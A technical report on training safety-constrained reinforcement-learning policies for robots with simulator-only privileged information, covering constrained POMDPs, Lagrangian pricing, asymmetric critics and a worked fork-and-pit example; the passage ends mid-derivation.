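# Training safety-constrained policies with simulator information the deployed policy never sees

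## Hidden hazards, safety costs and what a simulator can reveal

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that picks an agent's actions, by trial and error, so that actions leading to more numerical reward become more likely. Robots are slow and expensive, and they break, so engineers often train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the robot. The simulator stores the exact position of each obstacle and the friction of each patch of ground because it needs them to compute how objects move, while the robot has only a camera and perhaps a few other sensors. Information that is available during training but not given to the deployed policy is called privileged information.

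In safe reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events such as collisions and keeps it separate from the reward. The designer also sets a cost limit, which is the largest expected total cost the policy may incur. Problems arise with hidden hazards, which are sources of cost that the policy's current observations do not reveal, such as a pit around a corner or a cyclist behind a van. The simulator has the coordinates of these hazards but the robot does not, so the designer must decide how much of that information to use in training.

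### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal model is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP. In the version that Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use, the environment is at each step $t$ in a true state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, whose probability depends on the state, and takes an action $a_t$. It then collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the state moves on. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. With $d$ as the cost limit, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

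$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Reward and cost both depend on the true state, but the policy can act only on the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, the sequence of observations and actions so far. The latest observation alone is generally not enough, since a pit seen ten steps ago is still there after it has left the camera's view.

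A history supports a belief, the probability of each true state given that history. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write out the update, which is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\ \propto\ \Pr(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the environment's dynamics, and the factor in front raises the weight of states that are likely to have produced the new observation. Lambrechts (2025) notes in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability* that an agent that knows its belief can discard the history, but that agents usually don't know it. Computing the belief requires a model of the dynamics and the sensors. Most learned policies instead use a recurrent network or a window of recent observations.

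A policy that keeps only the last $l$ steps can lose safety as well as reward. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the safety loss by assuming that when two agents with different pasts take the same action and receive the same observation, the gap between their beliefs shrinks by at least a factor $1-\kappa$. Under that assumption, a policy's expected cost computed from the windowed model differs from the true value by at most $\delta(l)=2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)^2$. A designer who wants a guarantee must therefore train against the tighter limit $d-\delta(l)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the window must be at least ten steps long for $\delta$ to fall below 0.2. The assumption fails for some of the most important hazards, such as a pit that never moves. If only one of two agents has looked into the pit, and nothing they observe afterwards gives information about it, their beliefs will always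 differ.

### A fork with an unseen pit

In an example invented for this report, an agent at a fork must choose between a short corridor and a detour. The corridor gives a reward of 10 but has a 0.2 probability of containing a pit the agent can't see. If the agent enters the corridor and the pit is there, it incurs a cost of 1 and still collects the 10. The detour gives a reward of 6 and is always safe. Before choosing, the agent may look, which reduces its reward by 1 and reveals whether the pit exists. The cost limit is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

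Entering the corridor without looking earns a reward of 10 at an expected safety cost of 0.2, twice the limit. Taking the detour earns 6 at no safety cost. An agent that looks first finds the corridor clear with probability 0.8 and earns 9. Otherwise it finds the pit, takes the detour and earns 5. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, also at no safety cost.

None of these is the best policy within the limit. Looking has zero cost, so the agent can earn more by going in blind some of the time and still stay within the limit of 0.1. If it goes in blind with probability $p$ and looks otherwise, its cost is $0.2p$. The limit therefore allows $p=0.5$, which gives a reward of 9.1, halfway between 8.2 and 10. Mixing blind entry with the detour would earn only 8 at the same cost.

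| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in blind | 10 | 0.2 | no |
| Take the detour | 6 | 0 | yes |
| Look, then choose | 8.2 | 0 | yes |
| Look half the time, go in blind half the time | 9.1 | 0.1 | yes, exactly |

The best "safe" policy tosses a coin and, on tails, walks into an unchecked corridor because of how the problem is defined. Ho and colleagues point out that a constrained POMDP, unlike an ordinary POMDP, may have no optimal policy that avoids randomising. They also describe "stochastic self-destruction", in which an optimal policy takes an action even though its latest observation puts the expected cost above the limit. In their example, a rover must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. The rover has a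 sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the belief in rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, but the optimal policy still drives in. It may do so because the limit applies only to the average calculated at the start, and runs in which the sensor reports no rocks bring that average down.

To fix this, they impose the limit again after every history, counting the expected cost already incurred. At the fork, this stricter rule forbids blind entry, because an agent that has just stepped into the corridor unchecked has already incurred an expected cost of 0.2. The best remaining policy is to look and then choose, which earns 8.2, so the stricter rule lowers the reward by 0.9. Most of the training methods that follow limit only the average cost, and a report that a policy "satisfies the constraint" normally means only that its average cost is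 within the limit.

### Putting a price on cost

Learning algorithms handle rewards more easily than limits, so a common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price. Write $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy. The method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two moves. The policy improves its score at the current price, and then the price moves according to the cost $\hat{C}$ that the latest policy actually ran up:

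$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat{C}-d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a step size. Cost above the limit raises the price and cost below it lowers the price, though never past zero. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, a method for camera-driven simulated robots, use an augmented version that also penalises the square of the excess. Planners that already have a model of the environment can adjust the price in the same way: *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) describes one that does so while it searches through possible futures.

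In the fork, going in blind scores $10-0.1\lambda$ and looking first scores $8.2+0.1\lambda$. The two scores are equal at $\lambda=9$, where both are 9.1, the value of the best policy within the limit. The detour scores $6+0.1\lambda$, which is 2.2 less than looking first at every $\lambda$. A learner that always switches to the highest-scoring policy goes in blind when $\lambda$ is below 9, which incurs a safety cost of 0.2 and pushes $\lambda$ up. When $\lambda$ is above 9, the learner looks first and incurs no safety cost, so $\lambda$ falls. As a result, $\lambda$ hovers around 9 and the learner alternates between two policies, and only their average meets the limit exactly. If the engineer stops training at an arbitrary moment, the robot may get the blind policy. The guarantee that Zaccaria and colleagues prove for their algorithm is also a bound on the average violation.

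The price update needs a measured cost, and something has to do the measuring.

### Where the true state enters training

In simulation, the simulator itself nearly always measures safety costs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used set of test environments in which a small robot must reach goals, push boxes or press buttons. The environment assigns a cost when the robot enters a marked hazard area, touches a pillar, or touches or displaces a fragile vase. It detects these events by comparing the robot's true position with the true position of each object. In some tasks the robot gets only camera images, but the environment assigns the cost even if the hazard is not visible in them. The older Safety Gym works the same way. According to *Safe CoR* (2024), the environment supplies the cost function and registers a violation whenever the agent enters a hazard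 zone or hits an obstacle.

The simulator computes the cost label, the number attached to each step of experience, from the true state, even in experiments described as free of privileged information. Huang and colleagues, for example, test an "unprivileged" variant of their method on Safety-Gymnasium, but that variant still learns from costs that the simulator computed from hidden positions. Their comparison therefore measures the value of adding further true-state inputs to the label.

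The label by itself does not harm what the policy learns. An agent that enters a corridor at the fork without looking receives a 1 in about one run out of five and a 0 otherwise. The average over many runs is 0.2, which is the risk implied by its history. If the agent looks first, the runs split into two groups with averages of 1 and 0. Each label shows where the pit was on that run, but the policy cannot tell the runs apart beforehand, so it learns the expected cost given the history, which is the quantity in the constraint. An agent can learn from the labels that corridors of this kind are dangerous one time in five and that looking is worthwhile, but not which corridor has the pit.

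Designers can put the true state into four other parts of the training process.

The cost critic is one component that can use simulator information hidden from the policy. A critic is a learned estimate of future reward or cost that the training algorithm uses to judge the policy's actions. It is discarded after training, so it can take inputs that the policy lacks, an arrangement known as asymmetric actor-critic ("actor" is another word for policy). *MUJICA* (2026), a controller for a robot with wheels on its legs, uses this arrangement. Its policy receives the current observation and a summary of the history. Its two critics, one for reward and one for constraint violations, receive privileged observations, because the safety of a movement depends on terrain properties that the robot cannot observe. (It enforces the limits with a penalty on violations instead of a Lagrange multiplier.)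 The critic does not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that any signal that depends on the state can go to the critic without biasing the policy's updates, and that a well-chosen partial signal could match or beat the full state in its tests. However, the critic must also receive the policy's history or memory, because a critic that receives only the true state can bias the updates.

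The simulator can also give the true state to a teacher, a policy whose actions a second, deployable policy (the student) learns to copy. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this privileged policy learning, and calls giving the true state to a critic privileged value learning. The difference matters for safety because a critic only evaluates the policy's actions, while a teacher supplies the actions to copy. At the fork, a teacher that sees the pit never has a reason to look, so its student may learn to walk in without checking for the pit.

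Simulator information can also supply training targets for a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations, rewards and costs in a compressed internal state. Huang and colleagues train two world models, one on 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the other on the true state. For a simulated quadrotor, the privileged inputs include the relative position of every hazard, the position of the goal and the quadrotor's own velocity and rotation. An additional loss pulls the camera model's internal state towards a richer one computed from both the image and the privileged inputs. The reward and cost predictors and the critics also use privileged information. Only the camera model and the policy remain at deployment. Such targets can train a network to remember what it has observed, but they cannot add information that its observation history lacks. In the pit example, the best prediction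 a world model can make before the agent has looked is a probability of 0.2.

The last part is a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action will lead to a violation. A filter with access to the true state can guard the teacher during demonstrations. If the teacher heads for the corridor, the filter finds the pit in the simulator's records and substitutes the detour, and the log records the detour. The recorded action therefore depends on the pit's position, even if the teacher itself received no privileged information. A student that copies the log learns actions that depend on the pit's position, but it doesn't have the filter that located the pit.

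None of these methods improves the best result the deployed policy can achieve. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) makes this point for rewards. In theory, training with extra state information leads to the same optimal policies as training without it, and the hoped-for benefit is faster learning. The same applies to the fork, where 9.1 remains the best reward within the limit for any policy that must look in order to know. Faster learning still matters, because a policy that needs ten times the available training budget to reach the limit won't reach it.

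### Origins of the two schemes

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues brought asymmetric actor-critic to robotics in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), crediting earlier work on multi-agent learning with the idea of giving the actor and critic different inputs. Their policy received camera images with depth, while the critic received the simulator's full state. They also used domain randomization, training across many simulated textures, lights and camera positions, and moved the policies to a real robot arm for picking, pushing and moving a block without any real-world training data. Baisero and Amato, in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), observe that each image showed virtually the whole workspace, so the tasks were in effect fully observable. The 2017 paper is therefore weaker evidence about hidden information than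 its later fame suggests.

The best-known teacher of the period is the driving agent in *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). They gave this agent a ground-truth map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and trained it to imitate about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. They then trained a student to predict the same waypoints using one forward-facing camera, its speed and a navigation command. The student learned first from recorded scenes and then by driving, while the teacher supplied the waypoints to predict in each situation the student encountered. The student completed every task in the original benchmark of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. That benchmark did not count collisions or red-light violations as failures, so Chen and colleagues analyzed infractions separately and found far fewer than in earlier systems.

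Both schemes were designed to speed up learning, not to meet a cost limit. Pinto and colleagues trained on a reward for reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues trained on the distance between two sets of waypoints and counted crashes only afterwards. Researchers later added the cost label, the second critic and the multiplier.

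## Theory: cost critics that see the true state

A cost critic can use the true state without biasing the policy's updates, provided that it also receives the policy's history or memory. This follows from a short averaging argument. A critic that receives only the true state gives wrong estimates for some actions, such as looking for hazards.

### Averaging over the belief

Let the policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ have adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. At a fixed price $\lambda$, training changes $\theta$ to raise $L=V_r(\pi_\theta)-\lambda(V_c(\pi_\theta)-d)$. The limit $d$ is a constant and has no effect on the direction of the change, so what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning on the modified reward $r-\lambda c$. Zaccaria and colleagues use this reduction in their algorithm, and they prove that the priced problem has the same best value as the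 constrained one. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result, gives the direction:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q_r(h_t,a_t)-\lambda\,Q_c(h_t,a_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $Q_c(h,a)$ is the expected cost from now on if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy, and $Q_r$ is the same for reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in $\theta$ that makes $a$ more likely after $h$, and the bracket sets the size and sign of that change.

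Suppose the critic also receives the true state. Its target becomes $Q_c(h,s,a)$, the expected cost when the agent has history $h$ and the world is in state $s$. The policy picks $a$ from $h$ alone, so the choice of $a$ carries no further information about $s$. The history value is therefore an average over the belief $b_h$:

$$Q_c(h,a)=\sum_s b_h(s)\,Q_c(h,s,a).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ does not contain $s$ either, so it comes out of the average:

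$$\sum_s b_h(s)\,Q_c(h,s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=Q_c(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

Summing over histories and actions gives the ordinary gradient. Baisero and Amato proved this for rewards in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. Their proof doesn't require the quantity to be a reward, so it also covers $r-\lambda c$, provided that $\lambda$ stays fixed during the step and does not depend on the hidden state.

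With a privileged critic, the policy therefore learns no more about the pit's position than it does from the cost label. The updates for entering without looking average out to the 0.2 that the history implies, no matter how precise the coordinates given to the critic are.

### Less noise, same optimum

An algorithm rarely has $Q_c$ itself. It has a learned value $\hat V_c$, the expected cost from a situation onwards, and it scores each action by the temporal-difference error

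$$\delta=c+\gamma\,\hat V_c(\text{next})-\hat V_c(\text{now}).$$

A positive error means that the action led to more cost than the policy's usual choice. The formula uses bootstrapping, which replaces the costs that actually follow with the critic's estimate for the next situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that full returns, the totals that actually follow, are noisy, while bootstrapped estimates are steadier but pass the critic's errors on to the policy.

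In the fork example, giving the critic the true state reduces the overall noise in its errors. Suppose the agent enters blind half the time and looks otherwise, with no discounting. Its expected cost before choosing is 0.1. With an accurate history-only critic, entering blind produces an error of 0.9 if the pit is there and −0.1 if it isn't, which averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.16. Looking always produces −0.1. With an accurate critic that is also given the true state, the value before choosing is 0.5 with a pit and 0 without. Entering blind then produces an error of 0.5 or 0, which still averages 0.1 but has a variance of 0.04. Looking produces −0.5 or 0, which still averages −0.1 but also has a variance of 0.04. Averaged over the two actions, the variance falls from 0.08 to 0.04, even though the variance for looking rises from 0 to 0.04.

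The reason the true state helps is not fully settled. Baisero and Amato argue that the history value already contains everything the gradient needs, so they reject the explanation that the critic passes on hidden information. They conjecture instead that the state is a convenient summary of the history, and that any other state drawn from the belief would work equally well. The claim about other states holds for the exact $Q$ values in their theorem, but not for the errors that algorithms compute from sampled costs, because the critic's value and the cost must then refer to the same pit. If the critic at the fork receives a second, imaginary pit drawn from the belief, the variance for blind entry is 0.20, which is higher than with no state at all. Ebi and colleagues give a more useful argument. Conditioning on a further signal can only lower the average variance of the return, so the critic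 has a less noisy target to fit. They add that such a target is not necessarily easier to approximate.

A critic that sees the true state leaves the optimum unchanged, but its effect on learning can be very large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trains controllers for a vehicle whose thrusters may fail. In one test condition, a policy with no memory and no input describing the fault scored 4.8% after ordinary training and 66.4% when its critic had received the fault data. The policy network was the same in both cases, so it could represent the better behaviour all along, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Adding recurrent memory as well raised the score only to about 70%.

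### A critic that cannot tell whether the agent has looked

A critic that sees the state but not the history must give "at the fork, pit present" the same value $v$ before and after the agent looks, because looking changes what the agent knows but not the state. However, the correct expected cost is 0.5 before the choice, since half of these agents are about to walk into the pit, and 0 after a look, since an agent that has seen the pit takes the detour.

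One-step temporal-difference learning finds that number by balancing its errors. In runs with a pit, the agent always passes through the state once before choosing, and in half of the runs it passes through again after looking. Going in blind gives the target 1, looking gives the target $v$ (the next state is the same state), and the detour after a look gives the target 0. The errors balance when

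$$0.5\,(1-v)+0.5\,(v-v)+0.5\,(0-v)=0,$$

so $v=0.5$. An agent that has just looked is in no danger, yet whenever there is a pit the critic assigns it a cost of 0.5. Averaged over runs, looking carries a charge of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 that it does not incur. Its true safety benefit over going in blind is 0.2, and the critic reports half of that.

The expected errors at the first choice, for each action the agent could take, are as follows.

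| Action | Correct | State-only critic, one step | State-only baseline, full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in blind | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Look | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Take the detour | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last column is correct because its only use of the critic is as a baseline, a number subtracted from the total cost that actually followed. A baseline $B(s)$ that depends on the state cannot bias the gradient. The policy's choice does not depend on $s$ once $h$ is given, so the baseline's contribution is

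$$B(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=B(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline can be badly wrong and do nothing worse than add noise. The bias enters when the same number stands in for future costs.

Most robot-learning code falls between these two cases. It blends one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with weights that shrink by a constant factor, commonly 0.95. Suppose the lookout point lies $k$ steps before the fork. An agent that looked and one that did not then pass through the same $k$ states before they choose, so every estimate that stops within those states gives them the same score. Only the longer estimates differ, and their share of the weight is $0.95^k$. Looking therefore keeps 95% of its credit when the fork is one step away and about half when it is 14 steps away, which is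 a little over half a second for a robot that makes 25 decisions a second.

Baisero and Amato prove two general results about such critics. The first is that the value of a state, with no mention of time, generally does not exist for a policy with memory. To define it, one would need the probability of each history given the state, and no such probability exists until one says at which step the agent is in that state. A learned critic still produces numbers, but its target keeps moving with the latest batch of data. The second result is that the value is generally biased even where it does exist. Two histories can support the same belief and still lead the policy to act differently. Their true values then differ, while the belief-weighted average of the state values is the same for both. Adding a clock to the critic's input would repair the fork, where every agent that has looked is one step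 older. It would not help if the agent could also wait for a step, because some of the agents at step two would have looked and others would not. (The proof covers endless, discounted problems. Cai and colleagues checked that the bias also appears in problems of fixed length.)

The bias disappears when each observation determines the state and the policy uses only the latest observation. The block-pushing arm that Pinto and colleagues trained in 2017 nearly met both conditions, so its state-only critic caused no visible harm.

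Baisero and Amato then compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. Two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, closely resemble the pit problem. The agent reaches a fork with a good exit on one side and a bad one on the other, and can learn which is which only by visiting a "priest" elsewhere. Only the policy trained with the state-and-history critic learned to solve these two tasks. At the fork, the state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The state-only critic also failed outright in two other tasks, settled slowly on worse behaviour in two more, and became unstable in another. It was competitive only in Car-Flag. These tasks have rewards and no separate cost, but the fork arithmetic gives no reason to expect a cost critic to do better.

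### What the price can repair

The multiplier offers some protection because it depends on the cost measured by the simulator, not on the critic's estimates. If biased scores lead the policy to incur too much cost, the multiplier rises. At the fork, this can even cancel the bias in theory. Assume that the reward estimates are correct and only the cost critic lacks the history. If the agent enters blind with probability $p$, balancing the errors gives $v=p$, so the critic wrongly assigns looking a cost of $0.2p$. Blind entry then scores $10-0.2\lambda$ and looking scores $8.2-0.2p\lambda$. At $p=0.5$, the two scores are equal when $\lambda=18$, twice the correct value of 9. The resulting policy earns a reward of 9.1 at a cost of 0.1, which is the best possible within the limit.

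This balance is unstable, however, because more blind entry raises the cost that the critic wrongly assigns to looking, which makes blind entry more attractive still. Suppose the designer caps the price at 12, well above the correct value of 9. An agent that starts out always going in blind has $p=1$, so the critic assigns looking the full cost of 0.2, as if it brought no safety. Blind entry then scores 7.6, the detour 6 and looking 5.8, so the agent keeps going in blind at twice the permitted cost. With a correct critic, looking would score 8.2 at the same price and the agent would switch to it.

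Even an uncapped Lagrange multiplier scales every action's estimated cost by the same factor, so it cannot shift cost from one action to another. Suppose the detour earns 8 instead of 6. Looking and then choosing now earns 8.6, and the best policy within the limit, half blind and half looking, earns 9.3. With the state-only critic, the multiplier settles at 10. Blind entry and the detour then both score 8, while looking scores 8.6 minus a mistaken penalty of 1, or 7.6. The agent therefore stops looking. It enters blind half the time and takes the detour otherwise, earning 9.0 at an average cost of exactly 0.1. Because this meets the limit, monitoring only the average cost would not reveal the problem.

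### The cost of a lossy memory

A state-only critic goes wrong because it lacks the history. A critic without the true state can go wrong too, if the policy's memory is imperfect. Lambrechts and colleagues measure the second problem. Their agent keeps a memory $z$, which a fixed rule updates from each action and observation, and an ordinary critic estimates $Q(z,a)$. Two histories that support different beliefs may leave the same $z$ behind, which they call aliasing. Write $b_k$ for the belief given the full history at step $k$ and $\hat b_k$ for the belief given only the memory. If the ordinary critic learns from $m$-step bootstrapped targets, the bound on its error contains the term

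$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\;\Big|\;Z_0=\cdot\Big]\Big\|_d .$$

The inner norm is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two beliefs' probabilities for any event. The outer norm averages over the situations the policy visits. This term is zero for a critic that receives both $s$ and $z$, because the pair determines how the world and the agent evolve. The other terms have the same form for both critics. They reflect the finite number of updates, the fit of the critic's features, and the difference between the situations the algorithm samples and those it reaches $m$ steps later.

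A memory that forgets the look at the fork illustrates the distance. After the look, the true belief in a pit is 1 or 0, but the belief given the memory is still 0.2. The distance is therefore 0.8 in a fifth of the runs and 0.2 in the rest, an average of 0.32. If the distance stayed that large at every step, with one-step targets and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula would give 64. Lambrechts and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1, so no true total can exceed 10. The bound identifies a source of error that the privileged critic removes, but it is far too loose to predict how much removing that error helps.

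A second theorem bounds how far the best policy found in training falls short of the best policy with the same memory. It contains another belief-mismatch term,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big\|\hat b_k-b_k\big\|_{\text{TV}}\Big],$$

and this too is zero for the privileged critic. Against that, one error can grow. The algorithm fits the critic's action scores with features that depend only on the memory, and scores that vary with the hidden state are harder to fit that way. Looking at the fork is an example: its correct score is a steady −0.1 without the state and either −0.5 or 0 with it.

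The assumptions are restrictive. States, actions and memories are discrete, the critic is linear in features chosen beforehand, and the memory rule is fixed. Every policy produced during training must also have some chance of visiting whatever the best policy visits. The analysis compares the learned policy with the best policy for that memory rule, so a better critic cannot make up for a memory that drops information about the pit. Both theorems are about reward. The critic theorem also applies to cost if each step's cost lies between 0 and 1, because estimating a fixed policy's total works the same way for cost as for reward. The policy theorem includes neither a cost limit nor a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training, and it gives no bound on constraint violations.

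Theory for other uses of the true state is even less developed. In a short survey of the field, *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) finds no detailed theoretical justification yet for world models trained on privileged information.

### Weighting by the belief

The gradient identity implies that the privileged critic is right on average, but an ordinary algorithm needs many runs to approximate that average. Cai and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions from complexity theory, the standard asymmetric algorithm can need more training episodes than any polynomial in the problem's size when the policy and critic are stored as tables. The algorithm's computation grows roughly in proportion to the experience it collects. These problems require a great deal of computation, so it must also collect a great deal of experience.

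Their remedy is to compute the average explicitly. After each round, the probability of every action following every history changes according to

$$\pi^{t}(a\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi^{t-1}(a\mid h)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_s b_h(s)\,Q^{t-1}(h,s,a)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The average sits inside the exponential, which matters, since the average of exponentials would give extra weight to an action's luckiest outcomes. At the fork, an analogous update for cost would use the expected 0.2 for blind entry at once, without waiting for runs with and without a pit to even out. To keep the computation manageable, the algorithm replaces the full history by a window of recent steps and the exact belief by a learned one. The loss from an imperfect belief grows at most in proportion to the belief's error and to the square of the episode's length.

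The algorithm uses the true state to learn the belief. It explores with policies that act on the true state, estimates how states change and what observations they produce, and computes beliefs from that model. Cai and colleagues prove that the whole procedure needs only polynomially many episodes. The best earlier guarantees without privileged information were quasi-polynomial, meaning they grew faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The computing time is still quasi-polynomial.

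Two details of the proof limit its use for hidden hazards. First, it requires that at every step, the observation probabilities under any two different beliefs differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. The fork violates this at the first step, where an agent that is sure of a pit and an agent that is sure of none would expect the same view. Second, the belief learner ignores states that are very hard to reach and redirects their probability elsewhere. This has little effect on the total when rewards are between 0 and 1, but it can have a large effect when a rare accident has a very large cost.

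The theorems and tests again concern reward. The tests used randomly generated problems with two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps. The new methods reached the highest rewards with few episodes, but on problems where the history reveals the state, their margins over the standard algorithm were often modest. In one case, a new method had an average reward of 7.10 with a spread of 0.48, compared with 6.41 and a spread of 0.91 for the standard algorithm. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that scaling the method to standard deep-learning benchmarks would take considerable engineering.

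### Smaller inputs for the critic

The simulator's full state may include thousands of numbers unrelated to danger, but averaging over the belief works equally well for only part of the state. In Ebi and colleagues' notation, $Q(h,i,a)$ averages to $Q(h,a)$ over the signals $i$ that are possible given $h$. The signal may even be the action of a teacher that sees the full state. The critic can use this action without bias, but a student that copied it might learn something unsafe.

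They propose two tests for choosing the privileged signal. The first runs before training, on episodes from any exploratory policy. It removes what the history and action already predict from both the signal and the return, then checks whether the remainders are related. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without, then compares their prediction errors. In a synthetic problem with five state features, the policy saw two and the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Giving the critic those four produced an average area under the learning curve of about 123,000, against 119,000 for all five features and 106,000 for no privileged signal. The spreads over ten runs were 16,000 to 18,000, so the gap between four features and five is too small to mean much. In one of twelve benchmark tasks, the critic with no privileged signal did best.

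These tests measure returns only in reward, so a designer who used them unchanged for a cost critic could discard the hazard. At the fork, an agent that enters blind gets a reward of 10 whether or not there is a pit. If the agent always enters blind, a test on reward would show no link between the pit's position and the return. The same test on cost would show the link. Ebi and colleagues also ran the first test on only 250 episodes, and a hazard that appears once in a thousand episodes would be missing from about 78% of samples that small.

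A state-and-history critic normally has its own recurrent network to process the history, in addition to the policy's. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that the critic can read the policy's memory $z$ instead of the history. The policy's action depends on the history only through $z$, the next state depends only on $s$ and the action, and the next memory depends only on $z$, the action and the new observation. Given $s$ and $z$, the rest of the history therefore has no influence on the future, and $Q(s,z,a)=Q(s,h,a)$ for every situation that can occur. This holds even if the memory is lossy, because anything it has lost cannot affect the agent's later behaviour. The argument fails without $s$, because two histories with the same memory may belong to different states. *Real-World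 Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a critic with the same kind of inputs to train robots that must search for things.

Louette and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated chase between two small quadrotors. The pursuer has a low-resolution camera that shows depth and marks the opponent, and it must come within 20 centimetres of the evader in ten seconds. The critic also receives the exact state of both drones and is told which flight pattern the evader is following. One arena is empty, and in the other the evader can disappear behind a wall with a gap in it. They trained each of four critics 20 times in each arena. The memory-state critic converged faster than the state-and-history critic, and its final performance was at least as good. It did slightly better than the biased state-only critic in the arena with the wall, but no better in the empty one.

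That is a much smaller penalty for bias than Baisero and Amato found. Louette and colleagues attribute the small penalty to the state, which in the open arena captures nearly everything relevant about the history. Their training settings may also have helped. They blend long and short estimates with the factor 0.95, so much of the credit for an action does not depend on the critic's estimates. A fourth critic, which received the state, the current observation and the previous action, failed to train a useful policy in either arena. They take this as confirmation that the critic needs memory, but that explanation is hard to accept because the state-only critic also had no memory, received strictly less information, and trained competent pursuers.

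The experiment's most informative result for safety is the crash rate, which barely depended on the critic. In the arena with the wall, the pursuer flew into the wall in roughly 35 to 40% of episodes with every critic that learned to catch the evader. A crash subtracted 10 from the reward, exactly what a capture added. Training had no separate cost for crashes, no limit on them, and no multiplier to raise the penalty if they continued.

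## Theory: safety estimates that assume the hidden state is known

A critic that receives both the true state and the policy's history estimates the current policy's future cost. Huang and colleagues instead base their framework, the asymmetric constrained POMDP (ACPOMDP), on the value of acting optimally when the state is visible. They conclude from it that agents without privileged information underestimate danger, but the inequality behind this conclusion is reversed for a policy that tries to avoid cost.

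### The framework and its theorem

An ACPOMDP has the same states, actions, rewards, costs and limits as a constrained POMDP, but it computes long-term values differently. It first solves the problem as though the agent could see the state:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

It then averages the results over the belief:

$$V_{\text{asym}}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s).$$

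The ordinary belief value, $V_{\text{sym}}(b)$, is the highest value an agent can expect if it must choose each action using only its belief. The paper proves that $V_{\text{asym}}(b)\ge V_{\text{sym}}(b)$ for every belief $b$ (Theorem 3.3).

The proof compares what the two agents may choose. A plan fixes what to do after each possible observation, and $\alpha(s)$ is the expected return of plan $\alpha$ from state $s$. The argument has three lines:

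$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_s b(s)\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\max_\alpha\alpha(s')\Big]\\
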